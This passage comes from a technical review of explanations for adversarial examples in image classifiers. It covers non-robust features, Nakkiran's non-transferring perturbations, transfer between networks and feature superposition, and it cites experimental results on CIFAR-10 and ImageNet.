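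Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on images perturbed using one ResNet-50. The better an architecture did on real images after this training, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinarily trained network of that architecture. They take this as a sign that the architectures that did better tend to learn the same non-robust features as the ResNet-50. The four stages do not involve architecture, so they do not predict this pattern.

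Two theoretical papers support the idea that perturbations contain information about classes. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* studies a network with one hidden layer, trained on mutually orthogonal images, and finds that even perturbations of a few pixels contain enough class information for a network to learn from. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* drops the orthogonality condition and proves that, for wide two-layer networks, training on mislabelled adversarial examples leads to the same predictions as training on clean images.

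Melamed's two-layer network shows where this information can come from. Because its weight updates are multiples of training images, its input gradient has the form

$$\nabla N(x_0) = \text{leftover starting weights} + \sum_j c_j\, y_j\, x_j, \qquad c_j \ge 0.$$

The perturbation therefore contains faint copies of one class's training images, minus faint copies of the other's. People may not recognise anything in a sum of thousands of pictures, but another network can learn from it. If the data lie on a flat surface, this sum runs entirely along that surface, and only the useless leftover part of the perturbation is perpendicular to it.

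### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran had already suggested a similar split in his reply to Ilyas and colleagues, with the gradient made up of an on-manifold part, which contains features of the target class, and a random off-manifold part. PGD steps along both, so features of the target "leak" into the perturbation. For example, an attack that makes a classifier label a dog as a plane might make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky.

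To remove the leak, he attacked one ResNet-18 while requiring ten others, trained from different starting weights, to keep giving the right answer. With $f$ as the network under attack and $f_i$ as the others, each step reduces

$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x, y_{\text{true}})\big].$$

The resulting perturbations fooled the attacked network about 99% of the time, almost as often as ordinary PGD. The table shows the share of perturbations that also produced the target class in a newly trained ResNet-18, and the results of retraining on CIFAR-10 with fixed targets. The last column counts an answer as correct if it is the target assigned to the image's true class, which is the answer a network would give if it had learned from the visible content.

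| Attack | Transfer | True label | Target of the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new network learned almost nothing about real images when it was trained on perturbations that did not transfer. This is a serious problem for the four-stage explanation, because Nakkiran's attack also moves images a short way across the original network's boundary and gives them the target label. By that explanation, the new network should recover the boundary just as well. The drawing has only one perpendicular direction, so it cannot show why only some perturbations help the new network learn about real images.

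His construction does make failure more likely with fixed targets. Keeping the ten other networks correct can add features of the true class, which are then paired with the wrong label. Random targets avoid this problem because the label is independent of the true class. When Crawford and colleagues used random targets, the retrained network reached 11.3% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for ordinary PGD.

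Engstrom and colleagues accept the counterexample. They reply that they claimed only that many adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do, so fixing other faults in a network would not make it robust. Nakkiran's perturbations fail to transfer, which they take as further evidence that transfer depends on shared features.

They doubt that leakage explains their result. If PGD leaked only a little information about the target, a network trained with fixed targets should still rely mostly on the visible content, but theirs relied more on the non-robust features. Nakkiran's PGD results are mixed, since his network favoured the true label under the L2 attack and the visible content under the L∞ attack.

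Nakkiran did not measure whether the leaked features were on-manifold. Repeating the retraining with the restricted attacks that Shamir and colleagues already have would test this. If a new network learned as well from off-manifold perturbations as from ordinary ones, Nakkiran's explanation would be wrong. If it learned nothing from off-manifold perturbations, then everything it learned from ordinary ones would come from their small on-manifold part, which was about 3% of the squared length in Shamir and colleagues' CIFAR-10 measurement.

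Crawford and colleagues estimated how common each kind of perturbation is under ordinary PGD. They measured how much a perturbation changed the output of four other networks, and compared this change with the typical difference between real images of the two classes. If the change was less than a tenth of that difference, the perturbation mostly exploited a quirk of one network. On CIFAR-10 this was true of 64% of successful attacks at an L∞ limit of 1/255, 40% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. So the smallest perturbations, which the dimpled manifold model is mainly about, are the least likely to contain features that networks share.

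Perturbations that exploit quirks are also fragile. Crawford and colleagues used Nakkiran's method to make some perturbations, limited to 16/255, then slightly cropped, rotated, flipped or recoloured the images. The attacked network then classified 86% of them correctly, while ordinary PGD examples kept their target label 95% of the time.

In another of Nakkiran's examples, overfitting causes the vulnerability. The images are all black or all white with slight pixel noise, their pixel values range from about −1 to 1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier is robust to changes of 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 was robust after one epoch, but once it had fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training images, changes of 0.01 per pixel altered its prediction on almost every test image.

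Retraining on the mislabelled images resembles the dimpling phase, because the wrong labels put examples of both classes in the same region and force the boundary to pass close to them. In this case, the dimples contain no useful information about the classes.

### Why perturbations transfer between networks

Chen and Liu (2023), in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, develop a version of Shamir's suggestion that perturbations transfer because networks share an image manifold. In their two-class model, a network's score is the product of two functions. One depends on the classes, and the other depends on the distance $d$ from a shape $G$ that the network has learned as an approximation of the manifold:

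$$\phi(x) = \frac{r-d}{r+d}.$$

The answer flips when $d$ exceeds $r$. If two networks have learned similar shapes, a point far enough from both shapes fools both networks. This can happen even when the network used to make the perturbation is inaccurate, which agrees with earlier experiments.

Random noise, however, does not fool a network nearly as easily as an attack does. If $G$ followed the manifold closely, it should, because every direction off the manifold would work about equally well. Chen and Liu allow $G$ to be wider than the manifold, so it could be thin in a few directions and thick in the rest. But then there must be a reason that different networks learn shapes that are thin in the same directions.

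Perturbations can transfer between two networks even if their gradients point in very different directions. Nakkiran's perturbations had an L2 length of at most 2.5, while the average distance to the boundary in Shamir's CIFAR-10 experiment was 0.3. If the boundaries are roughly flat, a perturbation of length 2.5 along one network's gradient crosses a second network's boundary 0.3 away when the cosine of the angle between the two gradients is at least $0.3/2.5 = 0.12$. The gradients can therefore be up to 83 degrees apart, and the component along the second gradient can make up as little as 1.4% of the perturbation's squared length.

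How well perturbations transfer depends on the networks and their training. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that different ordinary classifiers had almost no similarity in their adversarial sensitivities and that perturbations transferred weakly between them, while robust classifiers showed positive similarity and stronger transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also found that perturbations from adversarially trained models transferred better to other models, and that those from ordinary models transferred well mainly between close relatives, such as two sizes of DenseNet. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer between detectors of faked faces was strongly linked to shared pretraining.

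The shape of the image manifold cannot explain these differences, because it is the same for all networks trained on the same photographs, whether or not they are robust or closely related.

### Features that share directions inside a network

A newer explanation starts from how networks store information. A layer with $m$ neurons has room for only $m$ features at right angles to one another. If most features are absent from most images, the layer can store more than $m$ by letting their directions overlap. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, where activating one feature slightly changes the values read for others.

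For example, a network might store the evidence for four classes in two numbers, with "cat" and "truck" in opposite directions along one axis and "dog" and "ship" in opposite directions along the other. Its cat score is then the evidence for a cat minus the evidence for a truck, and its dog score is the evidence for a dog minus the evidence for a ship.

| Evidence | Original | After the perturbation |
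|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Dog | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Truck | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Ship | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Cat score | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Dog score | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The image still contains more evidence for a cat than for a dog, but the scores are tied. Half of the perturbation's squared length is in the truck and ship features, which have nothing to do with cats or dogs.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, use superposition to explain why perturbations look like noise. When hundreds of features overlap, an attack changes many unrelated ones at once. Gorton and Lewis also suggest that retraining on mislabelled images works because the perturbations combine useful features.

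Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the mechanism on artificial data where they knew every feature. The perturbations PGD found closely matched those they calculated from the overlaps between features, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

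The same work suggests that perturbations transfer between networks that arrange their features similarly. When the input features were unrelated, networks with different starting weights arranged them differently, and perturbations transferred only 5% of the time. When strong correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred. The arrangements need to match only up to a rotation, because rotating all the features together leaves the best perturbation in pixel space unchanged. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) makes the related point that attacks on the input transfer perfectly between networks that compute the same function, but attacks on internal activity transfer only if the networks' internal directions line up.

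The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. They tested whether the overlaps between classes in the output weights predicted how an attack changed the scores of classes other than the original and the target. The correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer but only 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. Without a narrow layer, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79 as stronger weight decay compressed the network's activity into fewer dimensions.

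Part of this correlation is expected, since two classes with similar output weights tend to gain and lose score together under any change. The correlation shows that attacks also affect other classes, but not that these side effects make the network fragile. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features, on ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. The autoencoders worked better on robust networks, which suggests that these networks have less superposition. In the last stage of the network, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many features as clean ones. But the activity of robust networks could also be easier to rebuild because they have stopped using non-robust features, so these results do not distinguish between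 the two accounts. They acknowledge that they cannot control superposition directly in real networks.

Superposition could explain why a perturbation takes one perpendicular direction rather than another, which the dimpled manifold model does not explain. Stevinson and colleagues expect perturbations that exploit interference between features to be off-manifold, because natural images do not activate features in those combinations. The direction would then depend on which features overlap, so it would not be random even if the perturbation looked like noise.

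### Looking for structure in the static

Averaging the perturbations could reveal a faint pattern they share, as it may in universal perturbations. In the fixed-target experiment on CIFAR-10, all 5,000 training images of one class move towards the same target, so a pattern that makes up 1% of each perturbation's squared length could make up about 98% of the average's squared length.

If the perturbations contain non-robust features, this pattern should help predict the target class on unaltered photographs. If superposition is the cause, the pattern should also contain traces of unrelated classes that match the overlaps inside the network. Leftover starting weights could add a common pattern of static within one network, but averaging over networks trained from different starting weights would reduce it. The dimpled manifold model predicts only that the pattern is mostly off-manifold.

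An average that still looked like noise would not rule out hidden features. A feature such as a fine texture may appear at different positions or with opposite signs in different pictures, so its copies cancel in the average. A convolutional network can still detect it in each picture.
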